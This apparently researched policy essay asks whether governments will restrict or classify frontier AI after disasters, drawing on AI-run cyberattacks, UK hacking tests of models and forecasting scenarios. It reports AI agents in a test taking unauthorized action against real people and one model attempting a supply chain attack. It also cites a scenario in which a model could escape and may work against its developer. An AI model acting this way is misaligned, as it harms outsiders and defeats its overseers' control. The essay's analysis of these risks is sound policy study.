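In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organizations. Anthropic blamed a group backed by the Chinese state in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into some of them, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). They used Claude to carry out the attacks and to get advice. Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its detection. A House committee asked the company's chief executive to testify, but there is no public sign that any government restricted a model.

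The attacks of autumn 2026 were far more numerous. Many of them used Artex, a program that a Chinese engineer had released that summer as a defensive tool. Artex is a harness, software that connects a separate AI model to hacking tools so that the model can work through an attack with little supervision. The developer withdrew the public code in October, but copies still circulate. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US officials think hackers tied to China probably used Artex against the FBI's national crime database, the Agriculture Department and a system used by the CIA. It is unclear how serious those breaches were.

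CISA said in early December that it had responded to "numerous" attacks with such tools on federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) lists recent breaches at several other departments, but officials have not linked all of them to AI. Firms that help victims recover told Reuters they had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, a wave that people in the industry call "Black October". One of the firms, Sygnia in Israel, reached full capacity on 29 October and began turning victims away, according to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026).

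Switzerland also confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded, including two on operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026)). Google reported what it believes was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, says the stolen data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

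The tracking site *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 177 reported attacks involving AI in 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 in all of 2025. Some of the rise may come from greater press interest, since the site counts only published reports. Of the 289 attacks listed since 2023, AI carried out 25 by itself and only assisted a person in 197.

Governments responded mainly by sharing information. The FBI published warnings in November and on 5 December, listing the industries that hackers had targeted and asking victims to report attacks (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). In September, after an earlier series of hacks by AI agents, President Trump defended his hands-off policy on AI by citing competition with China (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). The government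 restricted chips and asked for a pause in cryptography research that autumn, but the reported reasons were different.

This response was milder than the June directive, although the harm was real this time. One reason is that officials could not cut off access as they had in June, when a letter to one company stopped access to two models. Artex can use many models, and its code is already on many computers. American secrecy also would not have kept a Chinese engineer's program from Chinese hackers. The attacks mostly exploited known weaknesses, so publicity helped defenders more than attackers. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told ABC News, for *What is ARTEX* (2026), "we know how to defend against this stuff."

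Two episodes in one year are weak evidence, and a stronger response to the autumn attacks may still come. But an older case also suggests that costly cyberattacks don't always lead to secrecy. In 2017, the NotPetya attack caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide, by the White House's estimate. It spread partly with a hacking tool that had leaked from the NSA. The United States blamed Russia and imposed sanctions. Amid criticism of the NSA, the White House also published its rules for deciding when agencies should tell companies about software flaws, and security research stayed public.

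### What an attacker could do with a stronger model

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models that are probably much better at hacking than those behind most of these attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models beat it the first time the institute tested them, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

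| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The sample is also small. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were 78 percent, it would still succeed in twelve straight runs about 5 percent of the time. More importantly, every run used the same network, so the results can't be used to estimate the success rate against real companies' networks.

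Ordinary customers use the models with safeguards on, so the results are most relevant to someone who gets around the safeguards, steals the weights, or downloads an equally capable open-weight model. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, an open-weight model of similar skill would be released between March and June 2027. But the institute warned that its measurement does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

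Britain published these results within three weeks of the tests, and its National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses. The United States classifies its own hacking benchmark. The British example shows that a government can tell the public how dangerous a model is without releasing details that would help an attacker.

### Harm by a government's own forces

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US airstrike hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

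People still dispute whether AI contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven, an AI system the US military uses to find targets, had recommended the school site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said AI helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. Both accounts could be true, since an officer can approve a bad recommendation. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. If the intelligence was out of date, a human planner working without Maven might have made the same mistake. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

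The Pentagon began investigating the Iran school strike in March, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. There is no public sign that the government changed who may use or study AI models because of the strike.

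After Minab, the government needed only ordinary military classification to keep its conduct secret. That secrecy keeps outsiders from learning how frontier AI systems fail in war, though it falls short of making frontier AI itself secret. Officials have a stronger motive to hide this kind of harm than any other, because they may be to blame.

### Fraud and public disorder

Deception with AI has led governments to ban particular uses. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing law already restricted calls with AI-generated voices. Around the same time, fraudsters in Hong Kong used a video call with fake colleagues to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into paying them about $25 million. The police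 publicized the case as a warning.

Secrecy would make little sense after crimes like these, because the tools are cheap and common, and an employee who has heard of the trick is harder to fool. Riots set off by a convincing fake video would be more serious, but officials would probably want to control what people could post, which they could do without hiding any AI research.

### Limits on access, duties to disclose, or secrecy

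After a disaster, a government could limit who may use the model, require companies to report more, or restrict information about how it works.

| Response | When it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | One company runs the model on its own servers | Cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded |
| Duties to disclose | Others can repair the weakness or watch for the same attack | Details may help the next attacker |
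| Secrecy | Knowledge alone is dangerous and few people have it | Defenders and outside critics also lose the information |

Lawmakers worried about harm to the public may want more information from AI companies, as laws in California and New York show. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027. But both states passed these laws before any AI disaster, and legislators might be less patient after one.

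The US government also required more reporting from companies after a real attack. In May 2021 the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the eastern United States, shut it down for several days because of a ransomware attack. Within three weeks the government ordered pipeline companies to report attacks. The next year Congress passed a law requiring CISA to write similar rules for critical infrastructure generally.

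Most of this disclosure is to officials. California exempts companies' incident reports from public records requests, although its emergency office must publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027. The public therefore learns more than it would without the law, but much less than the state does.

Public agencies sometimes disclose their own incidents. During a routine test in 2026, AI agents at the AI Security Institute took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute published an incident report and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply chain attack. No criminal was misusing these agents, so the case is only indirect evidence about a disaster caused by misuse.

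### Why a biological attack might be different

Investigators can usually publish the flaw behind a cyberattack once a fix is ready, but a full account of how an attacker made a pathogen could serve as instructions for another attack. That fear led to the dispute over the H5N1 papers, and it would be much stronger if people had already died.

The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in autumn 2001 give some idea of the likely response. By February 2002, The New York Times reported, the government was withdrawing more than 6,600 technical documents from public release, most of them about making biological and chemical weapons. That May, Congress passed a law tightening controls on dangerous pathogens and requiring background checks for people who handled them. The September 11 attacks came only weeks before the letters, so it is hard to say how much of this the anthrax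 alone caused. Still, an actual attack led officials to hide information that had been public, which no cyberattack described above has done.

AI might push officials further towards restricting publication. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported testing whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published papers. If agents can do this reliably, limiting access to a dangerous tool achieves little while the paper describing it stays public. The institute also found that removing dangerous data before training works as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

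In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues against relying on secrecy. She points out that cyberattacks are common and that defenders already have ways to share information about them. Biological misuse is rare, the evidence about would-be attackers is highly classified, and no established channel exists for sharing it with AI companies, so a company may not know which requests to worry about. She wants government and industry to build a channel before a crisis, since more secrecy could leave developers unable to recognize an attack in preparation. Her argument is a good reason to tell a few vetted people at each company more, but a weaker reason to publish the same details to everyone.

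### What kind of disaster would make secrecy likely

Severity matters most when people expect a second attack. California's law counts a single incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The NotPetya cyberattack exceeded that dollar figure but didn't lead governments to make research secret, so financial damage alone is probably not enough. Mass deaths, or a long failure of electricity or hospital systems, would put much more pressure on officials, especially if nobody could quickly fix the weakness that the attack exploited.

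Officials would also need to know who carried out the attack and whether AI made a real difference. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect in the anthrax case, an American government scientist. Identifying the model can also be difficult, and reports name it in only 119 of the 289 attacks on the *AI Hacking Incidents* list. If investigators blamed a lone customer of an American company, regulators and courts would have a larger role than if they blamed a foreign state, in which case the matter would go to the intelligence agencies, which are used to keeping secrets. But a government can act on a mistaken early theory, and might do so after an attack that killed thousands.

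The type of model would affect which restriction officials chose. A company can suspend a closed model it runs, so limiting access would be the obvious response. If the attacker used stolen weights, officials would have reason to demand clearances and tighter security inside companies. If the attacker used an American open-weight model, officials could not undo its release, so they might block later releases and restrict the research behind them. If the model were Chinese, hiding American research would do little to prevent a repeat unless Chinese developers depended on that research.

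The government therefore seems most likely to make research secret after a deadly biological attack in which investigators could show that an open-weight model had turned published science into workable instructions. Even then, it could restrict biology research and leave most AI research open. It would have more reason to restrict AI research if the dangerous ability came from a general training method that other developers could easily copy.

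## What would hold governments back from secrecy?

If a government made AI research secret, even after a deadly attack, companies would lose customers and researchers, defenders would lose tools, and officials would face objections from Congress and allies. These pressures did not stop the Commerce Department from restricting two models in June 2026, though some of them may have helped end the restriction after 18 days.

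### Revenue and investment

Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026), and about $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) reports that about a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. If that share has held, a lasting ban on foreign customers would cost the company about $5.7 billion in revenue a quarter. Amazon, Google and other partners handled 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales, so they would have reason to lobby against a ban too.

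OpenAI depends more on investors. Its quarterly revenue reached $10 billion, but it is still far from making a profit, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The company was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Investors would be very unlikely to pay that price if OpenAI could sell its best work only to the government.

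Replacing private customers would be expensive for the government. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI and a related command system (Richmond, *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*). Sacra estimates that Anthropic alone was earning at an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

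A short shutdown is much cheaper. Anthropic has not published what the June shutdown cost, but its revenue that quarter averaged about $127 million a day, or $2.3 billion over 18 days. The company probably lost only a small part of that, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and, as Kahn reported, customers could still use weaker Claude models. Revenue growth slowed to 47 percent the next quarter, but Mowshowitz mainly blames unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI.

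Customers also had to move work to other models, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of employees who use AI. Anthropic has warned investors that the government could take the same action again and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Careful customers might now keep a second supplier, perhaps outside the United States.

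Officials can accept costs like these in an emergency, as they did in June. The losses grow each month a ban lasts, so commercial pressure is more likely to shorten a restriction than to prevent one.

### Foreign researchers

Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to a study cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report a similar figure for an older sample. Of the researchers at American institutions who had papers at a leading 2019 conference, only 31 percent had earned their first degree in the United States, and 27 percent had earned theirs in China.

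Fewer than 70 percent of leading researchers are foreign nationals, since many immigrants become citizens. Companies do not publish the figure, but if between a third and a half of the 70 percent who immigrated are now citizens, non-citizens make up about 35 to 47 percent of leading researchers. A clearance requirement would exclude more people than an export control, because export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens and clearance rules do not.

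The loss of immigrant researchers would be greatest in the most sought-after teams. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all 11 researchers it named were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Universities could not quickly train replacements, because international students earned nearly 60 percent of American doctorates in AI-related fields over the past decade (NSPC Batten, 2026).

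Some of the excluded researchers would probably go to China. Few have moved there so far. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 and ten had moved to Chinese ones. But losing even a few people can matter, because one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI.

The industry has defended its foreign staff with some success. Just Security cites a report that officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, and that companies' objections kept the ban out of the June executive order. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the letter to Anthropic imposed almost the same restriction on two models.

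The case for restrictions grew stronger in October, when the FBI arrested a Saudi employee of OpenAI for allegedly planting a recording device in the company's headquarters. The arrest set off a debate about foreign staff (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*). Six months earlier, a member of OpenAI's national security team had called such workers a "national strategic asset" and asked that they get a faster path to citizenship.

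Vetting could reduce the conflict. Just Security's article proposes a basic check for most employees, a closer one for people who use unreleased models, and the strictest for the few who can move model weights. Defense contractors have used similar systems for decades, but an AI company would have to put more people in the middle group because its researchers use unreleased models every day. Companies are already adding security staff. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 the year before (Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*).

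### Defenders who need the models

Banks, hospitals and software maintainers need capable models to find their own flaws before attackers do. A rule that keeps the best models from the public mostly restricts people who obey it, because attackers can use whatever they can download or steal. An open-weight model can fill part of the gap. The software platform Hugging Face used China's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article replied that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

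Officials can answer that they could let selected organizations use a model without releasing it to the public. When Microsoft, a member of Project Glasswing, uses such a model to repair its software, every hospital that installs the update benefits, even without access to the model.

This works less well for systems that only one organization uses, or for small firms that nobody thinks to put on the list. Jam Kraprayoon points out in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments by Rosen and O'Brien, that small contractors make up about 80 percent of the American defense industry and that Chinese hackers have used them to reach larger targets. Kraprayoon also says access alone would not make a hospital secure, because it has too little money and too few security staff to use a powerful model well. That weakens the defensive argument against secrecy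 a little, because a hospital that can't use the best model loses less when the government withholds it.

Defenders' needs are a better argument against a long restriction than against a head start of a few months. How long a head start can last depends on how soon someone releases an equally good open-weight model.

### How long a secret ability stays exclusive

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. They find the date when the best closed model was about as good as today's best open-weight model, and count the months since. The AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models but about as good as a Claude model released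 in February. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the newest estimate on 16 October in *Open-weight models*.

| Measured by | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
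| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Six months is a reasonable central estimate of how far open models lag in hacking. It might be too low, because developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. By Epoch's October figure, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking between mid-May and mid-June 2027.

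An ability becomes secret when a company's internal model first has it, which may be months before any release. If the company used the model internally for three months and open-weight developers then needed six more to match it, the ability would stay exclusive for about nine months. That period could be longer if the company never released the model, since nobody could distill it, and shorter if the training method leaked.

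Nine months is long enough to repair a flaw in a web browser but probably too short for every water utility to replace its encryption. Secrecy would give such organizations some time, but the government would need to use that time to help them, because the secret can't last forever.

Washington has little control over how much open-weight models limit secrecy. The White House framework reportedly does not cover open-weight models, and extending it to American ones would not affect the Chinese models that lead the field. Chinese officials could stop their companies from releasing their best models abroad. Open-weight models would then take longer to match American frontier models, and American secrecy would protect more than it does now. Open-weight releases can also show what models are able to do, but they do not reveal which companies have agreed to government review or what the NSA's tests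 contain.

### Criticism of secret oversight

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works on policy at OpenAI, has warned about putting intelligence agencies in charge of testing frontier models. Richmond reports that Ball fears "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated", with frightening results for civil liberties. He says about 15 people are improvising the policy without much knowledge of AI. OpenAI has an interest in his argument because it sells access to models. But the danger he describes is real, because outsiders cannot check whether the NSA holds back a model for safety or for its own advantage.

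Officials can reply that the NSA knows more than any civilian agency about how states attack computers. That expertise supports giving the NSA a role in testing but does little to justify hiding the rules, and Britain publishes even its test results. Ball himself noted a report that the NSA respected Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which suggests that an intelligence agency can be a careful customer.

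More open testing has some support from both parties. Senator Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Blumenthal, a Democrat, sponsor the bill for testing at the Department of Energy. But that department also guards nuclear secrets, so it could run a secret program if Congress did not require it to publish results. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank behind Rosen and O'Brien's collection, wants qualified outsiders to test models too, partly because government staff may not keep up. Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections, and from January they will run committees that can demand the unpublished framework. Hearings could embarrass the administration, though members of Congress often agree to read sensitive documents in private.

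Allied governments buy American models and help test them, and they have reason to object because the June letter covered every country, including close allies. In October, Conner still listed it as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally that cannot count on access can pay for its own models or use Chinese ones, and American companies would then lose sales. Washington could exempt allies, as the Commerce Department's rules already allow for some technologies. But allies cannot rely on getting an exemption, since Congress cut off even Britain from nuclear secrets in 1946.

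AI companies have asked for public rules, partly because each wants to know that its rivals are following them too. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to competitors if it stops using AI to improve AI. A secret agreement with each company would not assure any of them that its rivals were following the same rules. Employees are another source of pressure, since staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns on AI policy (International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026)).

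Companies may still be poor defenders of openness. They hide their own methods, and OpenAI's chief executive has endorsed government control of code-breaking research. Their reliance on foreign staff makes secrecy difficult, but it also gives the government a way to punish a company that resists. Rahman reports that Anthropic told investors its political positions could bring "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

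### Public products and secret internal work

Most of these pressures weaken if the government lets companies keep selling ordinary products built on weaker models. It could restrict only the strongest internal models and keep its rules secret. The United States already has part of this arrangement. Anthropic sells Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted organizations, under a framework that outsiders cannot read. Companies still choose much of the secrecy about their internal models.

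Nuclear power offers an encouraging precedent for mixing private and secret work, since the 1954 division between private reactors and secret weapon designs has lasted more than seventy years. That line was easier to draw, however, because power stations and bombs are different devices, but the same AI model can repair a bank's software or break into it, and a better training method improves both abilities.

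Open-weight models also limit how far the products on sale can fall behind the secret ones. Suppose open-weight models trail closed products by six months, and officials delay every American release by two months. The American products on sale would be only four months ahead of free alternatives. With a six-month delay, they would have no lead left. The lead would shrink less if open-weight developers depend on distilling American products, because the delay would slow them too. But customers already have alternatives. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

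The 30-day review in the June order fits within that limit, but a rule holding models back for six months probably wouldn't. Officials could hold back a single dangerous ability for longer by having companies train the public version to refuse certain requests. That would preserve most of the revenue, but the ability would stay restricted only while those safeguards worked.

Companies use internal models throughout their research, so a rule that allowed only cleared employees to use them would slow the work that keeps those models ahead. Requiring clearance only for a small code-breaking team would do much less damage. If automated research widened the gap between internal and public models, officials would have more to protect, and the public would have more reason to ask what companies were hiding.

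Full diffusion looks less stable than a mixture of diffusion and secrecy, since a single report about Fable 5's safeguards interrupted it. Full secrecy would mean losing foreign sales and many of the best researchers, and Chinese developers could keep releasing models anyway. The mixture also suits the companies and officials who would have to maintain it, because companies keep their customers and officials see new models first.

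Partial secrecy will probably last longer than full openness or full secrecy, but what is kept secret could keep changing. After an attack, officials can lengthen a delay before release or restrict another research topic without announcing it, while a company that wants a restriction lifted has to persuade them in private. Because the rules are secret, the usual commercial and political opposition may not form until customers notice that something is missing.

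## When do forecasters expect a shift to secrecy, and how likely do they think it is?

The best-known forecasters expected the American government to take charge of frontier AI, a more drastic change than a mixture of public products and secret internal work. The two most detailed accounts put this between late 2026 and 2028. These forecasters wrote scenarios, which describe step by step how events could unfold, and mostly stated their confidence in words. Others have given probabilities, but mainly for nationalization and similar events. Those probabilities are only a rough guide to secrecy, because a government could nationalize an AI company and keep selling its models, or leave every company in private hands and classify its research.

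### A government project by 2028

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the boldest prediction in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he wrote that a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, would be under way "by late 26/27/28".

He thought the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, as scientists, executives and officials came to agree that AGI was close. He expected a frightening demonstration along the way, such as an AI system that helped novices make bioweapons or hacked critical systems by itself. The discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American labs might add to the alarm. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

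Aschenbrenner thought this could happen without literal nationalization. The government might work with AI labs through defense contracts, as it does with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or set up a joint venture with them. Private companies would develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

He expected the government to act late and then suddenly, as it did over Covid in March 2020. He also cited the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about it in 1939, but the full American effort began only in December 1941. If the government took equally long, a little over two years, to act on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the project would start in mid-2028, still within his range.

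Aschenbrenner called the project "inevitable", but his argument better explains why the country might need it than why it would happen, since officials may accept some risk of theft instead. Elsewhere in *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that the government would eventually demand a security crackdown. The public can't easily check the prediction about leaks.

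In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) compared the predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or had evidence in their favor, but most of the political ones had not come true. The labs had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened export controls. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, which made the political assessment partly out of date, though it would still hold for the merger and the funding.

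Another review, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which its author wrote partly with AI, found one clear mistake among eight of Aschenbrenner's major predictions. He had expected open-source models to fade, which would have made American secrecy more effective.

### Theft, clearances and a leak in *AI 2027*

The most detailed scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models do more and more of its research.

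| Month in 2027 | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January | A new model, Agent-2, triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress and might be able to survive on its own if it escaped | The company withholds it, and only a small group, including a few dozen officials, knows its full abilities |
| February | Officials learn how well Agent-2 hacks; China then steals its weights | The President puts off nationalization but tightens security terms in a defense contract; after the theft, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team |
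| May | The President sees an early version of the next model | The contract requires clearances within two months for anyone who works on the company's models |
| August | The White House realizes that AI now dominates AI research | The government wiretaps employees and draws up a plan to seize rival companies' data centers |
| October | A whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the newest model may be working against the company | Officials join company leaders on a committee that helps run the company |

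In this story, a contract imposes much of the secrecy. Some employees lose their jobs or their influence under the clearance rule, including some non-Americans and people who sympathize with AI safety, because the latter might become whistleblowers. The company doesn't tell Britain's AI Security Institute about the new models, since it had promised to share only those it was about to release. The public can still buy a weaker model, Agent-3-mini, starting in July. This resembles Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos.

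The October leak is a disclosure, unlike a theft or an attack. The public learns for the first time that the newest model exists, has dangerous abilities, could take most office jobs and may be out of control. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The government responds by tightening its control over the company, so the leak increases oversight but not necessarily openness.

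The supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives the reasons for expecting the theft. It predicted that the leading American companies would reach RAND's Level 3 for protecting weights in 2026, a level too weak to stop a determined state, and that China would steal a model in early 2027. The US government would find out within a month. Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at AI security workshops. They largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and that companies would probably need government help to reach Level 5. People who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than other experts do.

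A company that meets a security level could still have its model weights stolen. Dean defines each level as a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching kind of attacker from taking the weights within two months. If a company faced six such attempts in a year, each with an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one theft would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.95⁶).

One critic of *AI 2027* thought it naive to assume that China could steal the weights only once or twice, especially since it could also copy a model's abilities from its outputs. A co-author replied that a second theft was very plausible and that the choice had been a toss-up. The scenario included only one, the co-author said, because the company and the government could quickly make another attempt slower and harder, and because China was only two or three months behind by then and had less to gain. Another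 researcher, who had commented on a draft, guessed that China would probably have stolen the weights again, because models were getting smaller and easier to compress, so limits on how much data could leave a data center would give less protection.

The events of 2026 partly support the reader who raised copying models from their outputs. American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling many models, and nobody is known to have stolen a leading American model's weights. Distillation is spread across thousands of accounts and many months, so officials have no single moment of discovery like the one in the scenario. That may be why it has so far led to advisories and diplomatic complaints rather than security clearances.

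The *AI 2027* team called 2027 its modal year for AGI, meaning the single most likely one. Its members' median estimates were later, and they never presented these dates as their average expectation. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, notes that apparently nobody connected with the project expected events to move as fast as they do in the story. The team built the story by repeatedly choosing the most plausible next step, which can still produce a story that is unlikely as a whole. If ten steps in a row each had an 80 percent chance, all ten would happen only about 11 percent of the time.

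### A warning shot and a secure data center

For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year studying how the United States could build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under government protection, and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and former intelligence officers. The trigger they described is a "warning shot", which could be a shocking demonstration or a serious attack or accident. This would lead security agencies to take the danger seriously, and the President would hear proposals ranging from locking down the labs to nationalizing them.

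They predicted that if the country launches such a project, officials will recognize the need for it "abruptly" and wish they had prepared. A government could order secrecy in a day but be unable to enforce it against foreign spies for years, because some of the necessary security measures take months or years to develop. In April 2025 they thought the country might have to start building a large secure data center within months.

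Harris and Harris also described a trigger that may already exist but isn't publicly known. A former Pentagon technology official told them that if legislators knew how badly spies had compromised one lab, many would want to "shut this all down". He meant moving the most sensitive research out of insecure companies. The timing of the shift would then depend on when Congress learned of the compromise.

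Mythos and the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 were fairly clear warning shots. The government responded with an 18-day ban on two models and a series of warnings. Such events can therefore alarm officials without leading to anything close to a national project.

National security practitioners disagree about whether they would get a clear warning of AGI. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 of them between April and July, most with experience in the US government. Thirty-nine percent were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AGI, and another 39 percent were skeptical. The respondents' median date for AGI was 2032, several years after Aschenbrenner's. Officials who expect AGI that late will probably see less need for a crash program in 2027.

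### What the scenario writers said in 2026

Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the pace in its scenario. If all the events in the scenario unfolded at that pace from its publication in April 2025, the theft would move from February 2027 to about February 2028, and the clearances to the middle of 2028.

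Later evidence fit the scenario's schedule better. In April, *AI 2027 Tracker* counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only four as behind. The rest were just emerging or too early to test. It also compared Mythos to Agent-2, the model that OpenBrain withholds in the scenario. Around the same time, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before looks close to the scenario's schedule, but it covers overall progress, while the scenario's figures cover only algorithmic progress.

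AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a recommendation. It describes a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, summarizes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In his summary, several "Mythos moments" convince the American government that it is losing control, and it offers China a joint system of regulation.

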